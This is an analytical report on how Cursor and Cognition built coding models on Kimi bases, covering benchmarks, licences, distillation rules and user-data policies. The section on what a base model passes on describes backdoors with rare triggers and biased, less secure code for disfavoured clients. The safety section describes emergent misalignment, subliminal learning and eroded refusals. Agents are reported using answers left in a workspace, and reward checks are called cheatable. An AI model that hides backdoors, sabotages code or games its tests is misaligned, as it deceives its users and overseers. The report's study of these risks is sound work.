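Reinforcement learning seems to have widened the range of problems Cursor's model could solve. On tasks held out of training, the model's average score rose, and so did the number of tasks it solved at least once in K attempts. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If that were the only effect here, the average score would have risen while the number of tasks solved at least once stayed flat.

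Cursor's main benchmark is CursorBench, which it built from its engineers' sessions. In one task, an engineer reports that a program shows a failure message even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to work out from the source code and server logs, which contain unrelated warnings, that a build tool has mistranslated one declaration. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Cursor gives no score for the model between mid-training and reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain of about 25 points came from each stage.

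The gains on public tests are smaller and depend on the harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness and Composer 2 scored 73.7%, but Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi in its own set-up. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, while Kimi scored 47.3% in Cursor's harness and 50.8% according to Moonshot. Some of the CursorBench gain probably comes from familiarity with Cursor's tools. Federico Cassano told Sequoia Capital that how certain tools behave is very hard to describe concisely to a model, and that post-training helps.

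For Composer 2.5, Cursor started again from the same Kimi checkpoint and relied more on artificial tasks, such as rebuilding a deleted feature. Cursor also found a way to correct single mistakes in long attempts. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, records how the model's probabilities change, and trains the model to produce those probabilities without the reminder. A user's complaint could in principle serve the same purpose as the reminder, but Cursor's example uses an automatic error message.

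### Cognition's gains over its bases

Until November 2026 Cognition did no mid-training of its own. It took Kimi models that Moonshot had already trained heavily for agent work and added reinforcement learning. The base of SWE-2, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the reward for an attempt is

R = S − λₑC

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λₑ is a penalty that depends on the effort level the user has selected. A more expensive attempt pays off only if it raises the chance of success by more than λₑ times the extra cost. With a penalty of 0.05 per dollar, spending another $2 must add at least 10 percentage points. With a penalty of 0.01, 2 points are enough. The model therefore learns to work briefly at one setting and persistently at another.

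The table compares each Cognition model with its base model on two benchmarks. The SWE-1.7 scores come from *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), and the SWE-2 Flash scores come from *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (Cognition, 2026).

| Model and base | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 from Kimi K2.7 | 30.1% → 42.3% | 72.7% → 81.5% |
| SWE-2 from Kimi K3 | 44.2% → 50.0% | 88.3% → 92.8% |
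| SWE-2 Flash from Inkling-Small | 21.5% → 45.5% | 64.7% → 89.2% |

Even before Cognition trained it, Kimi K3 scored higher than SWE-1.7 on both tests. On FrontierCode, Moonshot's K3 scored 14 points higher than its K2.7, a larger gain than Cognition's training added to either model. Inkling-Small gained far more, but it started from a much lower score and also received mid-training on a few trillion tokens.

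FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark, so its results call for some caution. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and that a solution fails if it has any fault a maintainer would not accept. Their involvement makes the tasks more credible, but Cognition still chose what to measure and trains its models towards the same idea of good code. Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, scores 25.6% on FrontierCode, below the unmodified Kimi K2.7. It does much better on Cursor's own benchmark, and buyers can expect each company's test to favour its own product.

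Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) says SWE-2.1 was built by "pure reinforcement learning" on Kimi K3. It scored 41.3% on a newer version of FrontierCode, against 24.1% for SWE-2, so reinforcement learning could still improve the base model beyond SWE-2's level. Cognition compares SWE-2.1 with Moonshot's later K3.1 instead of with K3. K3.1 scored lower than SWE-2.1 on FrontierCode (19.9%) but higher on Terminal-Bench 4.1 (59.7% against 50.0%).

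### How far "trained on user sessions" fits each model

The description "trained on users' sessions" fits Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, because users' acceptances and rejections supply its reward. It fits Grok 4.5 more loosely. Cursor wrote that its data let the model learn from existing software as well as from developers' exchanges with agents, so the trillions of tokens of Cursor data include a good deal of ordinary code. Even two trillion tokens would still be a large amount, about an eighth of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2, according to Digital Applied (2026). Cursor hasn't published how much of its data came from sessions or how much the data improved Grok.

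Most of Composer's improvement seems to have come from training on simulated tasks. Real-time RL on Composer 1.5 raised the persistence of its edits by 2.28%, a small but useful gain, and the model had already had a long training run on simulated tasks. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* lists "production feedback loops" as part of what went into Composer 2, along with mid-training and large-scale reinforcement learning, but Cursor's technical report attributes the gain over Kimi only to mid-training and reinforcement learning. Sessions also influenced Composer 2 less directly. They supplied the CursorBench tasks, and traces of an earlier Composer supplied questions for choosing the base model.

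The companies' figures on computing power don't show how much user sessions add. Lee Robinson of Cursor attributed about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 to the Kimi base and the rest to Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85%. If the two figures count the same things, Cursor used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base, and nearly six times as much on Composer 2.5. Cursor's share is substantial, but it counts training on simulated repairs together with training on real customers' repairs.

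Windsurf's SWE-1 can reasonably be described as trained on users' sessions, since the company presented users' interactions as its main advantage, though it did not say how they entered training. The evidence for later SWE models suggests other sources of improvement. For SWE-2, Cognition tripled the number of simulated environments and used earlier checkpoints of the model to make its automatic checks harder to cheat. For SWE-2.1, it added tasks in science, cybersecurity and making programs run faster.

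Users seem to have contributed to these models mostly through complaints. Customers told Cognition that SWE-1.7 explored too much and overthought simple tasks, and its successor started editing much sooner. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes giving an unfinished model to a small group of users to collect feedback for tuning its behaviour. A company can change a reward in response to such feedback without putting anyone's session into the training data.

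Measuring how much user sessions add would require comparing two versions of the same agent, one trained with sessions and one without. Tencent made this comparison with its completion model and found a large difference in acceptance. The published gains for Composer 2 and SWE-2 reflect all further training combined.

### How Composer 2's base became public

When Cursor launched Composer 2, it mentioned continued pretraining but did not name the base model. TBPN Digest's *Cursor's Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2 with RL fine-tuning* (2026) reported on 20 March that developers had since found a Kimi identifier in Cursor's configuration. Robinson confirmed the finding and presented it as a success for open models. Cursor named Kimi K2.5 as the base and explained the choice in its technical report. For Composer 2.5, it named the base in the launch announcement.

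Building on Kimi was a normal technical choice, and Moonshot's licence allows it. Kimi K2 and K2.5 are released under a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Moonshot's one added condition is that a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the Kimi model's name in its interface. This also applies to derivative works. In November 2025, Cursor announced annualised revenue of over $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, which is well above the revenue threshold.

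Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and described the company's access to the model, through Fireworks, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, but outsiders can't tell whether this one waived the display condition. In May, Digital Applied still described the attribution question as publicly unresolved. Even if a company complied strictly with the licence, its customers would learn only the name of the base model. The licence does not require a company to test what it builds or to report what its further training changed.

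### Why Cognition advertised a "fully American" model

Cognition disclosed its Chinese base models and acknowledged that some customers worried about them. The day after launching SWE-1.7, Cognition (2026) wrote on X that concerns about these models "are real". Four months later it introduced SWE-2 Flash as "fully American". SWE-2 Flash is built on Inkling-Small, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, and has about a tenth as many parameters as SWE-2.

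Cognition's stated reasons are that companies and governments doing sensitive work need to run a model on their own infrastructure and observe what it does, and that researchers need access to the parameters to study misuse. Those reasons would apply to an open-weight model from any country, so the national label is probably meant for buyers who won't accept a Chinese base or whose rules forbid one.

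The label comes with weaker performance. SWE-2 Flash beat every American open-weight model in Cognition's main comparison but trailed SWE-2 on most of the tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scored 20.0% against 27.3%. Customers also can't yet inspect the parameters freely. Cognition had trained the model for cybersecurity work and held back a public release because attackers could use the same skills. It promised to share the parameters with trusted partners instead.

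### What a base model passes on

Further training changes a model most in the situations that the training tasks cover. A coding task seldom raises the status of Taiwan or asks for software to track dissidents, so the reward for good code gives the model little reason to change how it responds to either. Cursor's method also includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = E[ log q(x) − log p(x) ]

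where q is the probability that the model in training gives to an output x, p is the probability under a reference model, and the average is over outputs from q. The penalty keeps training stable by discouraging large departures from the reference. It may also help to preserve habits that nobody at Cursor has examined.

Tests of Chinese models give some idea of what those habits might be. The US standards agency NIST evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking on cybersecurity, programming, science and mathematics, and compared its "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment score" with those of GPT-5 and a Qwen model. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the models gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases and otherwise repeated official doctrine,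 changed the subject or refused.

These results come from questions and answers, not from coding agents at work. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked hundreds of politically sensitive questions in several languages, with and without an agent harness. Chinese models usually favoured official positions less when they ran inside a coding harness, and also when the instructions placed them at an American company. Some versions of Qwen that others had trained further also showed less of this lean, though it still appeared in some answers. A company can therefore reduce the lean by training a Chinese base model further, but it can't confirm that the lean is gone by testing a few questions.

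For programming work, requests for harmful software matter more than political opinions. Cognition reported that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns. Cognition then trained SWE-1.7 specifically for what it calls trustworthiness, and said the model matched American models on Cognition's own evaluations. In one surveillance scenario, Cognition (2026) ran each model eight times inside a coding harness, and Kimi complied every time while SWE-1.7 always refused.

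A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but eight refusals don't show that a model will always refuse. If SWE-1.7 complied in 31% of such cases, it would still refuse eight times in a row about once in 20 tries (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The 87% figure also makes Kimi look more permissive than a random sample of requests would, because Cognition counted only tasks that other models refuse. The comparison still supports the limited conclusion that the base model had a weakness and that training aimed at it changed the model's behaviour in at least one realistic test. Ordinary training for better code might not have done so.

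A base model could also pass on a tendency to write less secure code for particular customers. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Hirundo asked Qwen3-Coder to build the same kind of application for different clients. The model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. The chance that the application exposed users' private data to one another was 28% higher when the client was a Hong Kong democracy group. After Hirundo modified the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, the gaps disappeared, and the model built working applications as often as before on ten other tasks.

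The percentages are relative, so their importance depends on how often the model already makes such mistakes. A 19% increase raises a failure rate of 40% to about 48%, but a rate of 5% only to about 6%. Hirundo also sells the kind of modification it tested. As of 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team. No shipped Composer or SWE model is known to start from Qwen, so the result is a reason to test Kimi-based models the same way, but not evidence that they share the flaw. Cognition has run this type of test. It wrote that its trustworthiness evaluation checks whether a model writes less secure code depending on whom it works for.

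Hirundo found its gap by varying an obvious detail, the client's name. A backdoor is harder to find because it is a behaviour deliberately planted to appear only after a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. If the trigger occurs in one of every million requests, a test with 10,000 ordinary requests has only about a 1% chance of including it. Later reinforcement learning probably wouldn't remove the backdoor either, because training can't penalise an action the model never takes. None of the results described here suggests a backdoor in a Kimi model, but good behaviour on ordinary tests can't rule one out.

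### Can training for code weaken a model's safety?

Further training can also damage safeguards that the base model already had, even when nobody intends it to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions and then gave them harmful requests. The share of these requests that Meta's Llama 2 answered harmfully rose from under 1% to about 16%.

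In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant inserts security flaws into code without telling the user. The resulting model gave malicious or power-seeking answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as the code itself.

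Both experiments trained models to imitate examples, whereas Composer and the SWE models learn mostly from rewards. Also, no company would deliberately train a product on 6,000 hidden flaws. But the experiments give reason to doubt that a base model's safety results still hold after training on code. Such training could accidentally weaken refusals, as with Llama 2, or deliberately strengthen them, as Cognition reports for SWE-1.7. Customers can learn which has happened only from a test of the finished model.

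Further training can change a model's dangerous skills as much as its refusals. NIST found that Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks. In Cognition's own runs of the benchmark, more reinforcement learning on the same base raised the score from 36.1% for SWE-2 to 80.0% for SWE-2.1. Evaluating K3 would have given little indication of that increase.

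The evidence on Composer is thinner. In addition to CursorBench, Cursor tested Composer 2 on ambiguous requests, following instructions, code quality, interruptions and whether it edits files when a user has only asked a question. Its report contains no test of refusals, political bias or whether security varies with the customer. *Recall not reasoning*, by the security company Endor Labs, included Composer 2.5 in a test of whether agents write secure code. Endor Labs found that the strong first scores were inflated because agents had often reproduced known fixes from memory and some had used answers left in the workspace.

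## May a company learn from sessions in which a rival's model did the work?

Cursor and Windsurf let customers choose a model, and many choose one from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The trace of such a session contains the code the rival's model wrote, its tool calls and anything it wrote about its reasoning, along with the customer's judgment of the work. Researchers call training one model on another's outputs distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a widely used and legitimate method, since developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The disputes are about distilling another company's model.

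### One trace, four uses

Suppose the programmer with the sales-tax bug had chosen Claude, Anthropic's model, and it made three edits. She kept two, undid the one that altered the monthly report, and corrected a label on the receipt by hand. Cursor could learn from this session in four ways, which differ greatly in how much they copy Claude.

The most direct is imitation. Training makes the new model more likely to write what Claude wrote, by minimising

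L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the negative log-likelihood that Cursor used to compare base models, now computed over the trace and with a switch mₜ added. The switch is 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for the rest. If mₜ is 1 on Claude's messages and tool calls, the new model learns to search the files Claude searched and to write the fix as Claude did. Cursor could drop the edit that the user rejected. Mid-training on whole transcripts normally sets mₜ to 1 everywhere, so it imitates Claude too, even if the company only wanted to teach the model how developers work. Setting mₜ to 0 on Claude's tokens would avoid this. The new model would still read them as context but would not learn to produce them.

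A company can instead train a reward model, a second model that predicts from a request and an edit whether the user will keep the edit. Claude's work supplies two positive examples and one negative. The coding agent then writes its own edits and is rewarded according to the prediction, so it never trains on Claude's text. It can still pick up Claude's style. Suppose users keep 80% of Claude's edits but only 60% of those by the company's own model. A reward model that can detect Claude's style will score edits in that style higher, which rewards the agent for writing like Claude, including habits unrelated to why users kept the edits. Training the reward model only on comparisons between edits by the same model would remove the clue that Claude's style provides.

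Reusing only the task copies much less of Claude's work. The company takes the programmer's request and the shop's code as it stood before Claude changed it, lets the new agent attempt the repair in simulation, and uses the shop's tests to set the reward. Nothing Claude wrote enters the training, provided Claude didn't also write the tests. Only the opening request can be cleanly separated from Claude's work, because a later message such as "put the report back" makes no sense without Claude's edit.

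The company can also learn from the user's own corrections, here the undone edit and the new label. Tencent's completion model learns in a similar way from the code a user finally settles on. The more of that code a rival's model wrote, the more this training copies from the rival. If Claude wrote 36 of the 40 changed lines in a programmer's final code, training on all 40 is mostly imitation of Claude, while training on only the four lines she typed copies almost nothing from it.

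### What the suppliers' terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement forbids using outputs to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid using the services to "develop models that compete with the Services". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, still listed this restriction in May 2026 in its summary, *Gemini API Terms of Service*.

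All three clauses seem to prohibit training a rival coding agent to imitate the model's answers, but they differ in what else they cover. OpenAI's clause restricts the use of the output, so it would still apply if Cursor obtained some code for an ordinary customer and trained on it a year later. Anthropic's and Google's clauses depend on why a customer uses the service, so Cursor could argue that it bought Claude's answer to help the programmer and only later decided to train on it. Anthropic would presumably reply that a company that stores answers in order to train on them has both purposes from the start. Reusing the programmer's request and code looks safest under all three clauses, because that material came from her.

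It is less clear whether a company may train a reward model on a rival's outputs. OpenAI's *Business terms* allow customers to train classifiers on outputs if they don't distribute the classifiers. A model that predicts whether a user will keep an edit is a classifier, and Cursor would never need to distribute it. But Cursor would use it only to train an agent that competes with OpenAI's, which the main prohibition appears to cover.

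Owning a model's output doesn't settle whether a company may train on it. Anthropic and OpenAI both assign outputs to the customer, so Cursor can own the code Claude writes, as far as Anthropic is concerned, and still have promised not to train a competing model on it. Outsiders can't tell from the public terms whether Cursor has broken a promise. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company typically uses custom contracts with large partners. Such a contract could be stricter than the standard terms, or could permit some of this training.

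A supplier would also struggle to notice a breach. Anthropic detects distillation by looking for huge numbers of near-identical prompts, coordinated across many accounts and aimed at a narrow set of skills. A company that trains on its users' sessions produces no such pattern, because the prompts come from programmers doing their own work and the company only saves the answers. The supplier would need to see the company's training data to know whether it had used those answers.

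Anthropic could recover only limited compensation by suing, because its standard terms exclude lost profits and cap most damages at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. The terms also let Anthropic suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the rule on competing models. For a coding tool whose users want Claude, losing access is probably a greater threat than a lawsuit.

### What Cursor and Cognition disclose

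Cursor's announcement of Grok 4.5 doesn't identify the models behind the agent sessions in its training data. Claude was very likely one of them, since Cursor was one of Anthropic's biggest customers, according to Semafor's *SpaceX wins big with Cursor*. Unless Cursor removed or masked the text that rival models wrote, Grok 4.5 learned partly by predicting it. It is reasonable to suspect that Grok 4.5 learned this way, but the announcement doesn't confirm it, and OpenAI doesn't accuse Cursor of training on GPT's outputs in its August notice, which sets out its grievances against Elon Musk's companies.

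Cursor's technical report on Composer 2 has a smaller gap of the same kind, since it doesn't identify who or what wrote the worked examples used at the end of the model's mid-training.

Cursor also mentions a use of other models that doesn't require copying their text. It designed many of Grok 4.5's training problems to be so difficult that "even frontier models fail at them", and someone has to run frontier models on the problems to find that out. If Cursor used Claude or GPT for this, those models helped select the training tasks but wrote none of the solutions. A clause about outputs might not cover this use, but a clause about the purpose of access might.

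Cognition's account of its recent models gives less reason to suspect that they learned from a rival model's work. Pan and colleagues attribute SWE-1.7's gains to reinforcement learning on automatically tested tasks, which doesn't require transcripts from a rival's model. It is less clear whether SWE-1 learned from such transcripts, because Windsurf trained it on interactions in an editor that also offered other companies' models.

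### Why suppliers cut off access, or didn't

In one of the best-known cut-offs, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf. According to AI Hackers, Windsurf complained that Anthropic had "cut off nearly all of our first-party capacity" for Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice, and Windsurf had to ask users to supply their own access keys. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for his company to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting customers. He didn't accuse Windsurf of copying Claude. Cognition bought Windsurf that July and announced that the editor again had full access to the latest Claude models. Windsurf was already selling its own model, SWE-1, before the cut-off, so Anthropic seems to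 have objected to the prospective owner.

OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor after SpaceX bought the company. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk's takeover, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The State of AI describes that testimony, from April, as an admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's data. The admission makes OpenAI's worry about SpaceX credible, though it concerns xAI's conduct, not Cursor's.

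By contrast, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said within hours of OpenAI's notice that the company would increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, according to The State of AI. Concern about copying can't easily explain why Anthropic restricted Windsurf but expanded its supply to Cursor, because SpaceX had already trained a general model on Cursor's data by August, whereas OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. IDC (2026), a market research firm, suggests that Anthropic's wider relationship with SpaceX may have mattered, including its access to computing power. Anthropic would have had a lot to lose from a quarrel with SpaceX, because in May it had agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus One data centre, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

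OpenAI then reversed its decision and did not cut Cursor off at the November deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the agreement adds stronger protections around how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams. OpenAI did not specify these protections in its announcement. They might keep GPT's text out of Grok's training data while allowing SpaceX to learn from users' requests and corrections in the same sessions, or they might exclude those sessions from training altogether.

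### Claude's outputs may already be in Kimi

Cursor and Cognition might have acquired some of Claude's skills without training on any Claude sessions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, whose Kimi models are the base for Cursor's Composer 2 and Cognition's SWE-2. Anthropic said that Moonshot's requests concentrated on tool use, coding and agentic reasoning, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct how Claude had reached its answers.

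According to Anthropic, such campaigns collect answers for a model to imitate, or produce thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, so Claude acted as the reward model.

Anthropic identified Moonshot from request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic is a competitor and published its conclusions without the underlying logs. It also didn't say which versions of Kimi were trained on the material, or how much the material improved them. Composer 2 may therefore have inherited something from Claude, but nobody outside Moonshot can say how much.

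Even if the accusation is correct, Cursor and Cognition did not necessarily break a contract. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from supporting someone else's attempt to train a competitor, and building on a finished model months later is hard to describe as support. Contracts are therefore a limited defence against copying, because they bind the company that opened the account but not everyone who builds on the resulting model.

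Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models probably lose the safeguards of the original. There is good reason to expect this, because imitation teaches what the examples contain, and millions of exchanges about code contain few refusals by Claude. Kimi K2.7 was willing to carry out 87% of the tasks that other models refused on human rights grounds, which is consistent with this explanation but equally consistent with Moonshot never having trained the model to refuse them. Cognition's work on SWE-1.7 also indicates that a later developer can add refusals to a base model that lacks them.

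### What passes along besides skill

A model that imitates another picks up its abilities and also its visible habits, such as how it names variables, when it asks a question and which security checks it leaves out. A reviewer can look for these habits in the training data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that some traits can also pass through data in which a reviewer would see no sign of them.

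The researchers instructed a model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't purely numbers in the required format, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In a more worrying version, the numbers came from a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, yet the model trained on the rest gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, against under 1% for models trained on numbers from ordinary models. Traits also passed through program code and through written reasoning about maths problems.

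The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, apparently because they began from the same initial parameters.

A simplified version of the paper's mathematical argument shows why the starting point matters. Let teacher and student start from the same parameters, and let d be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs on the training inputs change with its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJd. The part of this movement that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

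d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. Learning to match the teacher on any inputs, even lists of numbers, therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's parameters or leaves it neutral in that direction, and the trait can come along. With different starting points, the gap between their outputs reflects far more than d, and the argument no longer holds.

This result is mildly reassuring for a company that trains a Kimi-based agent on Claude's sessions. Claude and Kimi aren't known to share a base, so hidden preferences probably wouldn't pass between them in this way, although visible habits would. But models from the same company can share a base, as Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 do, since both are built on the same Kimi checkpoint. If Cursor trained Composer 2.5 to imitate Composer 2's sessions, a tendency such as avoiding difficult edits might carry over even after Cursor deleted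 every session that showed it.

Cursor hasn't said that it did this, and the experiments differ from normal production. In the experiments, each student model learned from a single teacher that was deliberately given a strong trait, while a company's data mixes many models, people and tasks. Still, suppliers' terms restrict copying between rivals, where hidden transmission of traits is least likely, and don't apply when a company copies its own earlier models.

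### Do the limits protect safety or incumbents?

The safety argument for these limits is that developers are responsible for how their models' skills are used. A developer can test its model and add safeguards, but it loses control of those skills if a customer can move them into another model. Anthropic warns that foreign developers could pass such skills to military and surveillance agencies, and that open release would spread them further. OpenAI cited a "new level of accountability" for how others would use Astra, then its upcoming model. The argument is strongest for skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and much weaker for skills such as correcting sales tax.

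However, the clauses are meant to limit competition, not danger. A company that trained a careful coding agent to copy all of Claude's refusals could breach them as easily as one that copied only Claude's skills. The clauses also don't require customers to test the models they build. The suppliers sell rival coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in these restrictions. An application company that follows the strictest reading of the terms must ignore much of what its customers do with the best models, which is some of its most useful evidence about good work.

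Anthropic can answer that the restriction is mutual, because its commercial terms also forbid it to train on its customers' content. That is a fair point about business customers, but it doesn't help a start-up that wants to catch up. Limits on rivals can also hinder safety work. When Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, AI Hackers listed benchmarking and safety testing among the blocked uses, but Anthropic told Wired that it would continue to give OpenAI access for those purposes. So a supplier can ban customers from building competitors and still allow testing, but it decides how much testing to allow.

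The terms look like commercial rules with a safety benefit in some cases. Imitating a rival's outputs without permission is hard to defend, because it breaks a promise and copies the most from the rival. Learning from users' requests and their own corrections takes little from the supplier, and whether it is acceptable depends mainly on what users agreed to. Outsiders can't tell which Cursor does. Cursor pays suppliers for the work their models do, so it should already know which model wrote each message in a trace. It could publish how many training tokens came from each model, and whether Grok or Composer learned to reproduce them.

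## What have users agreed to?

A company that trains on users' requests and corrections usually relies on a setting the user accepted. In Cursor, that setting is privacy mode, under which the company promises not to train on a user's code and prompts. Such settings can be opt-in, meaning the company trains on a user's sessions only after the user agrees, or opt-out, meaning it trains unless the user objects. Zero data retention is a separate promise by the firm that runs a model to keep no copy of a request or its answer after sending the answer.

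### Storing, training and sharing

"Not stored", "not used for training" and "not shared with suppliers" are different promises, and a setting may cover only one of them. A company can store a session without training on it, train on it without giving it to another firm, or send it to a supplier that keeps nothing.

In July 2026, users of Grok Build, a command-line coding agent from SpaceX's AI division, discovered that it kept uploading their repositories after they had switched off a setting called "Improve the model" (Ward, 2026, in *xAI*). A repository is the folder that holds a project's code and history. (SpaceX later gave the Cursor editor the name Grok Build too.)

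Zero data retention has exceptions too. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, a model supplier may store a conversation that triggers an automatic abuse detector so that it can investigate. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that zero retention doesn't apply when customers use their own access keys, and that some models require retention. For example, Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that Anthropic began keeping data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to support its safety work, despite zero-retention agreements with several business customers. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this, because a developer can't investigate an attack after deleting the conversation that produced it. In Cursor, models that require retention stay off until a customer's administrator approves them.

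Even in privacy mode, Cursor has to send a user's prompt to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google if she picks one of their models, and it relies on a contract to keep the prompt out of training. With privacy mode off, the firms that run models for Cursor may temporarily store inputs and outputs to improve performance. Cursor named three of these firms, Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks, until it removed the names in July 2026, according to the change history at ConductAtlas. With privacy mode off, Cursor may also share prompts and limited usage data with the maker of the chosen model, unless the user opened her account before 15 October 2025.

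Cursor's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also lets the company share personal data with any firm that controls it. But SpaceX took control of Cursor only in August 2026, a month after the release of Grok 4.5, which the two companies had trained partly on Cursor's data. The most plausible permission for that training is users' agreement that Cursor may "train our models", though it is unclear whether users understood "our models" to include Grok.

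### Defaults by product and plan

The table gives the date of each policy version. For Cursor's help page and Cognition's page, it gives the date of the copy used in the comparison. "Unspecified" means those pages do not settle the point. JetBrains makes code editors used by professional developers.

| Product and policy date | What the company may collect for training | Training by default | How long it keeps the data | Effect of opting out on older data |
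|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor (3 September and 23 November 2026) | Code, prompts, edits and other actions in the editor | Off for teams and enterprises; individuals choose | No fixed period | Unspecified |
| Devin and Windsurf (26 August 2026) | Customer data, including prompts and outputs | On for free, individual paid and Teams plans; Enterprise only with written consent | Interaction data "as long as needed" | Unspecified |
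| GitHub Copilot (27 April 2026) | Prompts, suggestions, nearby code, file names, repository structure, ratings | On for Free, Pro and Pro+; off for Business and Enterprise | No period in the announcement | None; collection stops from then on |
| JetBrains (7 July 2026) | Full prompts and answers, code, edit history, terminal commands | On for individuals with non-commercial licences; off for others until they or their company agree | One year | New collection stops; older data expires within a year |
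| Grok Build command-line tool (July 2026) | Coding sessions, if the user allows retention | Retention off for everyone since 12 July | Nothing by default | SpaceX promised to delete everything it had kept |

Large customers get the best terms, probably because they employ lawyers and can refuse to buy. People on free or cheap plans supply much of the data. Cognition treats free users least generously. Its terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Model Training Data Use and Opt-Out*, let paying customers opt out but not free users. On the Teams plan, only an administrator can opt out, so individual programmers can't keep their own sessions out of training.

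Cognition adopted this default recently. Windsurf had promised not to train on customer data unless users opted in, but that promise ended on 6 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Windsurf Security & Data Handling* (2026). The new terms of service had appeared on 1 July. The old terms applied for another 30 days, after which Cognition counted continued use as acceptance.

GitHub announced its change a month in advance in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). From 24 April, it would train on interaction data from individual plans unless the user opted out. Users who had already refused to let GitHub use their data for product improvement stayed opted out. Microsoft, GitHub's owner, may also train on the data, but outside model suppliers may not use it for their own training.

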